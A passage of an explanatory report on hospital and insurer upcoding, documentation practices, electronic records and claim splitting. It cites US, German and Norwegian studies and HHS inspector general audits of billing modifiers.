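| Unexplained | – | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The unexplained 4.8 stays are 69% of the total increase of 7.0, which is where "up to two-thirds" comes from. The margin of error for the prediction runs from 18.9 to 19.9, so the unexplained share could be between about 61% and 76%. The 13% is the growth that would have occurred without any change in coding, but *Hospital upcoding resulted in billions of extra payments, study shows*, a news item from ACDIS, an association of documentation specialists, presented it as the part of the increase due to coding.

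Crespin and colleagues use "upcoding" for any systematic shift toward more severe codes, including accurate ones, so their study measures coding intensity. The unexplained part of the increase can contain false codes, real conditions that hospitals used to leave out, and illness missing from discharge data. Laboratory results, for instance, are in the medical record but not in the discharge file. Because of this unmeasured illness, the researchers call their estimate an upper bound on the increase in upcoding, and the number of false codes could be far lower.

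However, the upper bound depends on the control variables, and one of them is based on codes. The researchers measured earlier health with an index of pre-existing conditions, which rose by 14% between 2011 and 2015 and by another 19% between 2016 and 2019. The average stay remained at 4.9 days throughout. Perhaps patients arrived much sicker and hospitals became more efficient at treating them. But if hospitals were just recording more old conditions along with the new complications, the researchers counted some of the extra coding as illness, and the true effect of coding could exceed the "upper bound." The conditions in the index overlap little with those that raise a stay's tier, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

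The study also leaves out upcoding in which a hospital picks a better-paid principal diagnosis or admits a patient it could have kept for observation. Because American hospitals switched to ICD-10 codes in October 2015, the researchers had to assume that upcoding stayed constant between 2015 and 2016. The study therefore misses any jump the switch caused.

Hospitals recorded some diagnoses much more often. Heart failure accounted for the most extra top-tier stays. In that DRG family, the code for a sudden worsening of chronic diastolic heart failure appeared on 2.7% of stays in 2016 and 20.6% in 2019. The disease can't have changed that much in three years. But the government issued guidance in 2017 on how to code the type of heart failure, so many coders may just have been following it. In pneumonia stays, the code for acute respiratory failure with low oxygen rose from 9.0% to 16.7% over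 the same three years.

The effect differed widely between states. The extra top-tier stays made up 14.5% of all the stays studied in Washington but only 3.6% in New York. They made up 7.6% of stays for Medicare patients, 5.5% for privately insured patients and 5.2% for patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes.

To estimate the cost, the researchers assumed that each extra top-tier stay would otherwise have been one tier lower. On that assumption, the average DRG weight was 1.7% higher in 2019 than it would have been with 2011 coding. Using national spending data, they calculated associated payments of $14.6 billion that year, including $5.8 billion from private plans, $4.6 billion from Medicare and $1.8 billion from Medicaid. This figure assumes that the five states are typical.

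The estimate also includes only growth since 2011. Crespin and colleagues cite earlier work by Cook and Averett, who linked the introduction of the current tiers to a 3% rise in DRG weights. If that rise accounted for all upcoding by 2011, the total for 2019 would be $40.6 billion, or 1.1% of all American health care payments.

Fraud is probably a small part of upcoding. Crespin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for a minority of the upcoding they measured, citing an estimate that Medicare's error testing found about $650 million a year in fraudulent upcoding of hospital and similar claims from 2010 to 2019. The comparison is rough because the testing checks claims against medical records, so a claim passes if someone has written the record to fit the code.

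### What hospitals and coders say

Many coding professionals reject the word "upcoding" for what these studies measure. In *MS-DRG "upcoding" results in 2/3 of growth*, Murphy considers it ordinary good practice for a hospital to ask a doctor to write "acute systolic" heart failure instead of leaving the type unspecified. He calls it "fraud," not upcoding, when hospitals report diagnoses their patients don't have.

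The disagreement is partly about a word, since Crespin and colleagues also say that more severe codes can be accurate. But accurate codes can still lead to overpayment. When hospitals start recording real but mild complications they used to ignore, patients who cost less to treat enter the top tier, and Medicare keeps paying the old price for that tier until it recalculates.

The hospitals' main factual objection is that their patients have changed. May makes it in *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, a response from the Federation of American Hospitals, which represents for-profit hospitals. May argues that new drugs and technology let healthier patients get treatment without being admitted, so those who still need a bed are sicker on average. May calls the resulting change "correct coding" and complains that the study doesn't mention the shift to outpatient care.

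Suppose 100 patients look the same in the discharge data, and 30 of them belong in the top tier. If 20 of the milder patients are now treated as outpatients, the hospital admits 80 and still puts 30 in the top tier. An equation based on the old mix predicts only 24 (30% of 80), which leaves six top-tier stays unexplained even though nobody has changed how they code. May's objection can therefore account for part of the residual.

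Moving healthy people out of hospitals can't account for the whole increase, though. It raises the share of top-tier stays but doesn't add any, so in this example the number remains at 30. In the five states, the number rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. More residents must have become severely ill, or hospitals must have coded more of them as severe.

The American Hospital Association, the main trade group, has also objected that data from five states can't support broad conclusions, according to Axios' *Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds* (2024). This is a fair criticism of the national dollar figure, particularly since Washington and New York differed so much, but the researchers found an increase in all five states.

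The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an aging population, more chronic disease and a case-mix index that rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. It describes the index as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the usual case-mix index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, and the DRG depends on the codes that the hospital submits. A hospital can raise its index by changing only its coding, so a higher index alone doesn't show that patients were sicker.

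Government agencies have disagreed about this kind of evidence. Murphy's *Note from the ACDIS Director* describes a report in which the US health department's inspector general found that the number of top-tier Medicare stays rose by almost 20% between fiscal years 2014 and 2019, while their average length fell from 6.9 to 6.4 days. The inspector general suspected upcoding and asked CMS to do targeted reviews of the hospitals that billed most heavily for these stays. CMS replied that without such reviews, it was unclear whether more efficient care, better technology or the switch to ICD-10 explained the trend. But it declined to do them, pointing to audits already under way.

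Murphy agrees with CMS that billing data can't show whether a diagnosis was valid, and that only auditors reading individual charts can determine this. He is right about individual claims. But by the same argument, the trend can't show that the hospitals' diagnoses were valid, and the reviews that might have shown this didn't take place.

### Emergency visits

Billing intensity has risen even more steeply in emergency departments. *Trends In Treat-And-Release Emergency Care Visits* (Janke, Gettel and colleagues, 2022) found that high-intensity billing rose from 4.8% of visits that ended with the patient going home in 2006 to 19.2% in 2019. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Upcoding isn't solely to blame for spike in 'high-intensity' ED billing*, a visit counted as high-intensity if the claim included the code for the top visit level or one of two codes for critical care. The sample grew from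 5.5 million visits at 311 departments to 14.5 million at 670.

Janke and colleagues estimate that changes in patients and their care would have produced 47% of the growth, or about 6.8 of the 14.4 percentage points, which leaves about 7.6 unexplained. Patients were older, had more chronic conditions and more often came with vague symptoms that could be serious, such as chest pain. The researchers also describe changes that claims capture poorly. Urgent care clinics have taken many of the minor cases, family doctors send complicated patients to the emergency department for quick tests, and hospitals are under pressure to send home people they would once have admitted. Ruling out a heart attack and avoiding an admission takes more work than treating a sprained ankle.

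The 47% may overstate the share due to sicker patients, because it includes changes in the care provided, and doctors decide how much care to provide. If a department orders more scans for patients who are no sicker than before, it isn't coding falsely, but the model still treats the higher bill as expected. But some of the unexplained half surely comes from patients whose claims don't show how ill they were.

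### Birth weights in Germany

Claims rarely contain anything an outsider could use to check a diagnosis. Birth weight is an exception, because true weights are spread smoothly and should not cluster just below a payment threshold.

Until 2003, German hospitals charged by the day for the care of newborns. Under the DRG system that followed, payment depends partly on birth weight and jumps at eight thresholds. *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) reports average payments for 2010 of €27,205 for a surviving baby in the weight group just below 1,500 grams and €13,848 for one in the group just above it. A difference of a few grams could therefore raise the payment by more than €13,000. Nobody can check the recorded weight later, because newborns normally lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days.

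In 2008, German birth records listed 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams, but only 65 between 1,500 and 1,519. If hospitals had recorded weights honestly, the two numbers would be nearly equal. Using national records of about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010, Jürges and Köberlein estimated how many babies would be expected just below each weight threshold that triggers a higher payment, and compared this with the number recorded. They conclude that between 2003 and 2010, hospitals moved 12,133 babies into a lighter category and gained about €114 million. The yearly number of babies moved grew from 562 to 2,012.

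More precise scales or different rounding habits could also change the recorded weights, so the researchers looked at weights that don't affect payment. Nothing similar happened after 2003 at 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 grams, or among stillborn babies, whose weight doesn't affect the hospital's payment. These checks make the German study much stronger evidence of false records than any of the American studies.

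Hospitals were already shifting some babies' recorded weights below 1,000 and 1,500 grams before 2003, when they still charged by the day, so money wasn't the only motive. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that hospitals may have wanted to report more very small babies, or better survival among them, in quality surveys. After 2003, upcoding was generally more common at thresholds with larger payment jumps, but this pattern came from the five thresholds at 1,000 grams and above. When the researchers followed the same threshold from year to year, upcoding was only weakly linked to the size of the jump. Staff may have responded more to memorable round numbers than to exact prices.

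Doctors and midwives were also selective about which babies' weights they understated. They did it more often for babies who were likely to need long and expensive care, and tended not to do it for babies with a low chance of survival, for whom the hospital would probably receive less. Jürges and Köberlein think that staff may find it easier to cheat when the false weight brings the payment closer to the real cost. Some false records may therefore partly correct a badly designed price.

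The babies don't seem to have received different care as a result. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann (2018), in *Is it good to be too light?*, examined German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that a recorded weight below a payment threshold didn't change the quantity or quality of care. Dafny's study likewise found that hospitals changed their records in response to price but not their treatment. Jürges and Köberlein also cite evidence of similar clustering in recorded weights in Japan, where birth weight limits how many days of newborn intensive care a hospital can bill.

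Norway's mostly public hospitals show a much weaker response. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* compares pairs of DRGs with and without complications. When the payment gap between the two DRGs in a pair was one DRG point larger (the unit in which Norway sets its DRG prices), the share of cases coded as complicated was 14 percentage points higher. The average gap was only 0.28 points, or about 4 percentage points in coding. When the gap for a given pair changed over time, coding did not change with it. The comparison over time is closer to Dafny's method, while differences between pairs can simply reflect different patients.

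A later study of individual patients, *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, found only a very small effect of price after accounting for patient characteristics, and none in the last five years it covered. It raises the possibility that hospitals were already doing most of the upcoding they could. If so, a flat trend could mean that coding has stayed at a high level. The Norwegian results may also reflect weaker incentives, since managers of a public hospital can't keep a surplus as profit.

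### Insurers do it too

Insurers that accuse hospitals of upcoding have a similar incentive in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays them more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. The government adjusts payments this way to stop insurers from avoiding sick people. More than half of eligible Medicare beneficiaries are now in these plans.

KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) illustrates the effect with a 73-year-old man who has diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member. His diagnoses give him a final risk score of 0.912, so the plan receives $10,943 for him. If the insurer searches his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, his score rises to 1.076 and the payment to $12,911. The insurer receives almost $2,000 (18%) more, even if he gets no extra treatment.

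Medicare uses data from patients in traditional Medicare to set how much each diagnosis adds to a private plan's payment. In traditional Medicare, doctors mostly record only the diagnoses needed to support a bill. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that members of private Medicare plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. Sicker members can't explain this gap, because the comparison is between scores for the same people.

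The gap still doesn't show how many of the extra diagnoses are false, because insurers may record real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out. Medicare overpays either way, because it sets the payment for each diagnosis using data from traditional Medicare patients, whose doctors record less. When hospitals add milder cases to a DRG tier, the tier's weight eventually falls, but heavier coding by insurers doesn't lower what a diagnosis pays because Medicare doesn't use their codes to calculate the payment.

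The law therefore requires CMS to cut all Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9%. In *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than for similar patients in traditional Medicare, and about 4% higher after the cut. MedPAC expects the remaining difference to cost $22 billion this year. It attributes another $57 billion in extra costs to the plans attracting people who need less care than their risk scores predict. Without these two effects, MedPAC estimates that the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare, so it puts the total extra cost of Medicare Advantage at $76 billion.

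The gap has been shrinking. MedPAC estimates that it was 14% in 2024, before the 5.9% cut, and attributes the decline mainly to a new risk formula that Medicare phased in between 2024 and 2026. The AHA's fact sheet still uses MedPAC's $40 billion estimate for 2025, which is much higher than the current one.

Insurers consider even the lower estimate too high. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that found a difference of only 1.5% to 2%. KFF explains that the CMS analysis applied the new formula to 2022, while MedPAC's 4% estimate is for 2026. Coding intensity has grown consistently over time, so the two estimates are compatible.

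Some insurers code far more heavily than others. MedPAC found that eight Medicare Advantage organizations had average coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare in 2024. But 16% of members were in plans that lost more from the 5.9% cut than their coding had added. Plans that code heavily can use the extra money for dental care or lower fees, which attracts members away from plans that code less.

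## How did providers shape medical records to support higher payment before generative AI?

Coders may bill only for what clinicians have written, so a hospital that wants better-paid codes needs a medical record that supports them. Documentation shaping means writing the record, or prompting clinicians to write it, so that it supports a better-paid code or an approval. Hospitals organized this work long before language models could draft notes. Their documentation specialists, often nurses or experienced coders, read charts while patients are still in the hospital. They look for conditions that doctors have treated without naming, or have named too vaguely to count toward payment, and ask the doctors to clarify.

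*Improving healthcare value*, an article on billing for hospital addiction teams, cites a 2016 national survey in which 90% of hospitals with structured documentation programs gained $1.5 million through a higher case-mix index. The figure does not measure how many of the added diagnoses were accurate. The article recommends regular audits to distinguish accurate documentation from upcoding, and dashboards that show hospital leaders the revenue from better documentation.

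### One query, step by step

Suppose a man enters the hospital in 2012 with a flare-up of chronic lung disease. His legs are swollen, and his doctor writes "heart failure" and orders an intravenous diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid. The next day a documentation specialist reads the chart. An ultrasound shows that the man's heart pumps out 30% of its blood with each beat, far below normal, and an X-ray shows fluid in his lungs.

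The specialist sends the doctor a written query that lists these findings and asks for the type of heart failure and whether it is acute or chronic. The doctor answers "acute systolic heart failure" and carries the phrase into the discharge summary. Systolic means that the heart squeezes too weakly, and acute means that the failure is new or has suddenly worsened. The coder then replaces code 428.0, unspecified heart failure, with 428.21. (These are codes from ICD-9, which American hospitals used until 2015. ICD-10 also has separate codes for systolic, diastolic and unspecified heart failure, as the clinical review *Heart Failure* sets out.)

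Code 428.0 doesn't count as a complication, while 428.21 counts as a major one. Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou's *Does the Adoption of EMR Systems Inflate Medicare Reimbursements?* gives average 2012 payments for this lung disease of $4,865 without a complication and about $7,900 with a major one. If the man has no other complication, the query raises the payment by roughly $3,035, or 62%. It changes the wording of his diagnosis but not his heart, his test results, his treatment or the hospital's costs.

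The ultrasound confirms that the heart failure is systolic, but "acute" is more debatable because it depends on a judgment about whether the patient has recently got worse. Adding "acute" is also what moves the stay into the top tier. If his legs had been swollen for months and he was just getting his usual drug through a drip, "chronic systolic heart failure" would be the better description, and that counts only as an ordinary complication.

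Professional guidance from ACDIS and AHIMA, the associations for documentation and health records staff, tells specialists not to lead the doctor toward an answer or mention payment. Staff have sometimes been more direct. In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016) repeat a story from Dafny's study of the 1988 price change, in which coding staff asked a medical resident to replace "urinary tract infection" with "septicemia," a far more serious diagnosis, because the hospital was "underpaid." Gowrisankaran and colleagues argue that stricter documentation rules and fear of penalties have since made coders much more careful.

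Even a neutral query can bias the record, because the hospital chooses which charts to question. If a department queries doctors only when the answer could raise the payment, it will correct omissions that cost the hospital money but not errors that raise its payment, even if every answer is true.

### Hospitals left half the money uncollected

The incentive for heart failure queries dates from October 2007, when Medicare introduced the current severity tiers. Until then, many chronic diseases counted as complications. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite figures from Medicare's rule showing that 77.7% of patients admitted in 2006 had at least one complication under the old criteria, while 40.3% had an ordinary or major one under the new criteria. Most chronic conditions no longer raised payment unless they had flared up. Chronic heart failure kept some of its payment value, but only if the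 doctor named the type.

In *Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals*, Sacarny (2018) estimated how much Medicare revenue hospitals could gain by specifying the type of heart failure on their claims. He ran each heart failure patient's claim through payment grouping software as the hospital had submitted it, then again with the unspecified, chronic systolic and acute systolic codes in turn. Hospitals could have raised their Medicare revenue by more than 2% by always specifying the type, but they captured only about half of that gain.

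Hospitals could earn this money at almost no cost, since doctors often already knew the details needed, yet hospitals differed greatly in how much they collected. Because many doctors work at more than one hospital, Sacarny could separate the doctors' habits from the hospitals'. About four-fifths of the variation came from differences in hospitals' ability to get their doctors to provide the documentation. Hospitals' and doctors' interests conflict because the hospital receives the higher payment, while the doctor does the extra writing for no extra fee. Hospitals with closer ties to their doctors, and those with electronic records, used the specific codes more.

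Hospitals where more heart attack patients survived also tended to code more specifically. Good management may explain both, but the correlation is some evidence against the idea that specific coding is a sign of a hospital neglecting patients for paperwork. It also means that the hospitals slowest to adapt, which lost revenue under the new rule, included many that were already giving worse care.

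### Templates, copied text and prompts

On paper, a doctor who wanted a secondary diagnosis to reach the discharge summary had to carry it forward from one daily note to the next. Electronic records let doctors do this with almost no effort. Gowrisankaran and colleagues describe software that shows a returning patient's old diagnoses in a window at admission, where the doctor can select any or all of them. The doctor can also "clone" text from one note into another. Decision-support tools suggest tests and prompt for the documentation that a diagnosis requires. Order sets, which bundle orders for a common condition, can uncover related illnesses that the hospital can bill for.

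These features prevent omissions, but they can also add false information. Carlson School of Management's *Audit helps curb misuse of hospital patient record systems* gives the example of a tuberculosis template that includes heart disease as an accompanying condition. If the doctor doesn't delete the line, a patient with a healthy heart is recorded as a more complex case, which pays more. This can happen by accident, and the finished chart looks the same whether or not anyone intended it. Ganju and colleagues also describe ready-made macros that record a set of symptoms and checks all at once.

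In 2012 the secretary of health and the attorney general warned hospitals in a letter not to use electronic records to bill for more care than they had provided. The letter followed reporting by the New York Times and the Center for Public Integrity, according to KFF Health News' *Study*. The Center for Public Integrity's *Cracking the Codes* (2013) found that emergency rooms had some of the sharpest increases in the use of expensive billing codes. Hospitals could set their own rules for grading emergency room visits, and Medicare seldom audited the results. One Medicare contractor told doctors that it might refuse to pay for visits with cloned notes.

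### Did electronic records raise hospital bills?

After more than a decade of study, researchers still disagree about whether electronic records lead hospitals to inflate their billing. Li (2014) found that hospitals moved more patients into better-paid codes after they adopted electronic records, and took this as evidence of inflated billing. The same year, Adler-Milstein and Jha compared 393 hospitals that had adopted electronic records with 782 similar ones that still used paper, as Healthcare Dive reported. Billing rose at essentially the same rate in both groups. This was also true of for-profit hospitals and others with the strongest reasons to exploit the software, according to the University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don’t increase Medicare fraud, study finds*. The result surprised Jha, but Adler-Milstein had suspected that hospitals were already billing as much as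 they could.

In *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) studied computerized order entry, a component of these systems that fills charts from templates and lets doctors copy earlier text. They also used the gradual rollout of Medicare's recovery audits, which began in three states in 2005, reached three more in 2007 and covered the whole country from 2010. Audits should reduce the extra severity in the records if order entry produced unsupported codes, but not if it only helped hospitals record real illness.

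They found that order entry raised reported severity enough to cost Medicare about $1 billion a year, and that audits weakened the effect. *Health Insurance and the Role of Health IT Systems* (Ganju, 2019), a talk on an earlier version of the work, used data from Kentucky, Maryland, Arizona and Florida between 2004 and 2013. Without audits, the share of patients with a major complication rose by 4.2 percentage points after a hospital adopted order entry, and the rise began in the year of adoption, not before. There was no detectable change in places with audits. The effect of audits was clearest where auditors could recognize templates and copied text.

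The result has limitations. When Ganju allowed each hospital its own time trend, the estimate for unaudited hospitals fell to 1.9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Maryland, one of the two states without early audits, also sets its own hospital rates, so its hospitals faced somewhat different incentives. A hospital under audit may also drop a correct code because defending it takes too much work.

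Gowrisankaran and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They distinguish upcoding from "costly coding," in which a hospital leaves out a real condition because documenting it properly is too much trouble. The 2007 reform made documentation harder, so software that eases the work should have become more valuable. They compared 1,522 hospitals that had electronic records by 2006 with 256 that still had none in 2009. The share of patients in the top tier fell steeply in both groups, but by 2.0 percentage points less at the hospitals with electronic records.

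The difference came entirely from patients who didn't have surgery. Hospitals with electronic records gained 2.67 points among these patients but lost 1.87 among surgical patients. This fits the theory, because complications are medical diagnoses and surgeons use the software less. Before the reform, hospitals also moved more patients into the better-paid code when the price gap widened. They no longer did so after the reform, which suggests that the effort of documentation had come to matter more than the price.

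Gowrisankaran and colleagues also examined complications that a hospital should have prevented, such as an infection from a urinary catheter. From October 2008, Medicare stopped paying extra for these if the patient acquired them in the hospital. A hospital that used software only to raise its income should have reported fewer hospital-acquired complications. Hospitals with electronic records reported more, mainly because they more often recorded whether the condition began before or after admission. The researchers regard this as complete coding at the hospital's own expense. But Medicare also refused the extra payment when the hospital's documentation was insufficient to show when the condition began. Changing "insufficient documentation" to "acquired here" therefore didn't immediately reduce the hospital's payment, though it might hurt its reputation. The test shows that the software made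 records more complete, but not that hospitals gave up money for accuracy.

### What could explain the disagreement

Gowrisankaran and colleagues calculate that the 2007 reform would have added $1.03 billion a year to Medicare's costs if every hospital had behaved like the early adopters. Ganju and colleagues estimate that order entry actually added $1 billion. Both teams find that software raised coded severity, but they disagree about whether the patients had the conditions, which claims data can't settle.

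"Costly coding" and upcoding also overlap more than their names suggest. A template that makes true diagnoses easier to document does the same for doubtful ones. Finding that providers add more codes when documentation is easier therefore doesn't show that the extra codes are correct.

Joiner and Lin, who had both worked on the earlier study with Gowrisankaran, used recovery audit results to try to go beyond claims data in *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* (2025). They examined 3.5 million audits from 2009 to 2015, covering about 70% of American hospitals, according to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*. Hospitals with advanced electronic records had 11.7% fewer underpayments than those without, but did not have more overpayments.

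This is the best evidence that electronic records help hospitals collect money they are owed, but weaker evidence that they don't help hospitals collect more than that. A template that adds heart disease to the chart also adds the support an auditor looks for, unless the auditor notices that the text is boilerplate. Nearly the whole study period also falls after audits went nationwide, when Ganju and colleagues would expect little upcoding from order entry anyway, so both studies could be right.

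Timing may account for some of the null results as well. In Ganju's data, the effect of order entry is almost zero when audited and unaudited hospitals are pooled, so a study that ignored audits would have found no effect. Definitions also matter, since Ganju and colleagues isolated order entry, while Gowrisankaran and colleagues counted a hospital as electronic if it had either order entry or decision support. Hospitals that used paper records could also hire documentation specialists and send queries without any of this software, which would make the two groups in Adler-Milstein and Jha's comparison look alike even if both were shaping their records.

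Audits did not end the general rise in recorded severity. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found that most of the 20 highest-paid DRG families shifted toward major complications between 2012 and 2016, adding at least $1.2 billion in payments. During those years, electronic records spread and hospitals focused more on documentation, and the study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

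### The case for fuller records

Hospitals have a good argument that many records were incomplete to begin with. A hospital that treats a complicated patient but writes a simple note is underpaid. *Hospital-Wide Intervention in Billing and Coding to Capture Complexity of Care* (2022) warns that lost revenue at nonprofit hospitals can reduce the amount and quality of care. Staff at the largest referral hospital in West Virginia compared the billing levels of its hospital doctors' visits with national benchmarks, and planned to improve documentation and coding if the hospital fell short.

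However, a benchmark is a poor guide to accurate coding because it only reflects how other hospitals code. If every hospital below the average raises its coding to match, the average rises, and hospitals that were at the old average appear to be undercoding.

Specific diagnoses can also improve treatment. Several drugs prolong life in systolic heart failure but do much less for the diastolic type, in which the heart squeezes normally but fills poorly. A chart that says "systolic heart failure" is therefore more useful to the next doctor than one that says only "heart failure." *Splitting Hairs in Heart Failure*, a study across ten hospitals, describes a note template that gathers key clinical data in one place and helps capture the patient's complexity. Because the template serves both treatment and payment, its presence is weak evidence of why a hospital installed it.

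Fuller coding also affects how hospitals compare on quality. Measures of deaths and readmissions adjust for how sick patients were, so a hospital that omits its patients' other illnesses looks worse than it is. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups* found that the shift was most notable in heart failure, pneumonia and chronic lung disease, which all fall under a Medicare program that penalizes excess readmissions.

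### Office visits after the 2021 rewrite

Adler-Milstein and Jha's study covered only inpatient stays, and a critic quoted by Healthcare Dive thought they should have looked at outpatient and emergency visits. Long notes could directly raise the payment for those visits. Under federal guidelines from the 1990s, the billing level of an office visit depended on the history the doctor took, the physical examination and the complexity of the decision. For a returning patient, only two of the three had to meet a given level, so a thorough history and examination could support the top level even when the decision was simple. Medicare also required the work to be medically necessary. A top-level history had to cover at least ten body systems, and a template could fill in normal answers for all ten with one click.

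Notes grew longer as a result. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade at an Academic Medical Center* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) covers 2.7 million notes and reports that the median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. By then, doctors typed only about 29% of the text in an average note, and the rest came from templates or copying. The payment rule gave doctors no reason to shorten their notes, but copying is also faster than typing, so billing wasn't the only cause.

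On January 1, 2021, Medicare and the American Medical Association stopped using history and examination to set the billing level of an office visit. Doctors now choose the level based on either the complexity of their medical decisions or the time they spend. They still record whatever history and examination are medically appropriate. If billing had been the main reason notes were long, notes should have become shorter after the change.

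Providers did not shape medical records to support higher payment, at least at first. In *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change*, Apathy, Hare and colleagues (2022) followed about 300,000 clinicians at 389 organizations from September 2020 to April 2021. They found no meaningful change in note length or in the time clinicians spent in the electronic record. But level 3 visits fell by 2.4 percentage points to 38.5% of the total, while level 4 visits rose by 0.9 points to 40.9% and level 5 visits by 1.9 points to 10.1%. The level 5 share therefore grew by almost a quarter.

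Doctors had only four months to abandon templates that took years to build, and they also write long notes to protect themselves against lawsuits. Some visits rightly moved to higher levels because the new rule counts work that the old one undervalued, such as time spent reviewing records before the patient arrives, so the higher levels don't prove upcoding. Medicare also raised its prices on the day the new rule took effect, from about $110 to about $131 for a returning patient's level 4 visit, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate.

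The rewrite also gave doctors something new to document. A visit can now qualify as level 4 if, for example, the doctor addresses two stable chronic illnesses and makes a decision about prescription drugs. A patient who comes in with a sore knee may also have high blood pressure and diabetes. If the doctor reviews both conditions and decides to continue the prescribed tablets, the visit qualifies, and the doctor can record this in two short sentences. The note will read much the same whether the doctor weighed the treatment carefully or only glanced at the medication list.

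## How do providers split services and time stays to fit payment rules?

A provider can also raise its payments without recording the patient as sicker, by changing how it divides care among codes, bills and days. This is called claim splitting. Its simplest form is unbundling, or billing separately for services that one code should cover. Government auditors have found a lot of unsupported unbundling in some specialties and almost none in others. The evidence is strongest where payment depends on time. Long-term-care hospitals often kept patients until the day Medicare's payment jumped, then discharged them.

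### Two characters that override an edit

The payment for a procedure normally includes the routine work around it. A nurse who gives a drug by infusion must first place a catheter in a vein, so a clinic that bills for the infusion may not also bill for placing the catheter. Medicare has enforced such rules since January 1996 through automated checks, called edits, in the National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI). CMS's *Medicaid NCCI Chapter 1 Policy Manual* (2026) describes the same design for Medicaid. Each edit pairs a "column one" code with a "column two" code. If a provider bills both for the same patient on the same date, the software pays the column one code and denies the column two code.

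Sometimes the clinic should be paid for both services. If the nurse places another catheter at a different site later in the day, the clinic can add modifier 59 to the second code to mark it as a distinct procedure. Modifier 25 marks an office visit on the day of a minor procedure as significant, separate work beyond the usual care that goes with the procedure. The software then pays both codes, but it can't check whether the modifier is justified because the modifier is just two characters.

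Providers once had to buy the list of edits, but they have been able to download it for free since September 2003. CMS revises it every quarter. The April 2026 update added more than 3,750 code pairs and deleted more than 4,800, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *April 2026 NCCI edit files now available* (2026). The list also shows whether a modifier can override the edit for each pair, so a billing department that checks its claims in advance can see which rejected pairs a modifier could let through.

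A clinic can also avoid an edit by booking the second service for another day, since the edits compare only services with the same date. The patient then makes an extra trip. The claim needs no modifier, so audits of modifiers can't detect the practice.

### What auditors found in the records

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has repeatedly checked modifiers against medical records. *Use of Modifier 59 to Bypass Medicare's National Correct Coding Initiative Edits* (2005) covers 350 code pairs from fiscal year 2003, of which 40% broke Medicare's rules. The inspector general estimated the improper payments at $59 million, about a quarter of what Medicare allowed that year for services that passed the edits with modifier 59. Only 15% of the pairs were clearly unbundled, meaning the two services weren't distinct, usually because the doctor had performed both in the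 same session, at the same site or through the same incision. In the other 25%, the records were missing or inadequate, or they supported a different code.

Software could have caught one of the errors. Modifier 59 belongs on the second code in a pair, but in 11% of 3.4 million pairs, the provider had attached it only to the first and Medicare still paid. The HHS inspector general recommended blocking such claims. CMS agreed but said it couldn't yet build the edit, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in January 2024.

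Patients with some retinal diseases need injections into the eye every few weeks or months. HHS OIG's *Medicare Payments for Evaluation and Management Services Provided on the Same Day* (2025) reports that in the year to May 2023, providers used modifier 25 to bill a same-day visit with 42% of the 3.3 million eye injections that Medicare paid for. In one case, Medicare paid $91 for the injection and $103 for a visit whose only purpose was to decide on the injection, so the modifier more than doubled the payment.

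Other specialties look very different. The HHS inspector general also reviewed foot doctors, in *Podiatrists' Claims for Evaluation and Management Services Did Not Comply*, and skin doctors, in *Dermatology Providers Generally Met Medicare Requirements for Evaluation and Management Services* (2025). The table's figure for skin doctors comes from a trade newsletter, CodingIntel's *Dermatology, the OIG and Modifier 25*.

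| Claims audited | Modifier | Reviewed | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code pairs, fiscal year 2003 | 59 | 350 | 40% |
| Eye injections, one California clinic | 25 | 95 | 95 (100%) |
| Eye injections, one Florida clinic | 25 | 73 | 57 (78%) |
| Eye injections, nationwide, 2022–23 | 25 | 24 | 22 (92%) |
| Podiatry, 2019 | 25 | 100 | 44 (44%) |
| Dermatology, 2019–20 | 25 | 95 | 1 (1%) |

Dermatologists use modifier 25 more than any other specialty. About 61.5% of their visit claims included a minor procedure on the same day, compared with 42% for podiatrists, yet dermatologists had a far lower error rate. This is probably because their visits more often involve real work besides the procedure. A dermatologist may do a full skin check and remove one suspicious mole found along the way, whereas a patient who comes for the sixth injection in a series often needs nothing else. A payer that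 chose claims for review by how often each specialty uses the modifier would start with dermatologists, despite their lower error rate.

The nationwide eye sample is small, and the $124 million that the inspector general called "at risk" is the total Medicare paid for those visits, not an estimate of the errors. Many of the errors seem to have been honest. For 15 of the 22 unsupported visits, the providers misunderstood the rule. For another five, they stated the rule correctly but their records didn't meet it, and for the last two they didn't answer. CMS had never spelled out what counts as a "significant and separately identifiable" visit on the day of an injection, and it suspended reviews of visit claims from March 2020 to May 2023. Still, a clinic has little reason to look for a misunderstanding that raises its income, so the mistake can last a long time.

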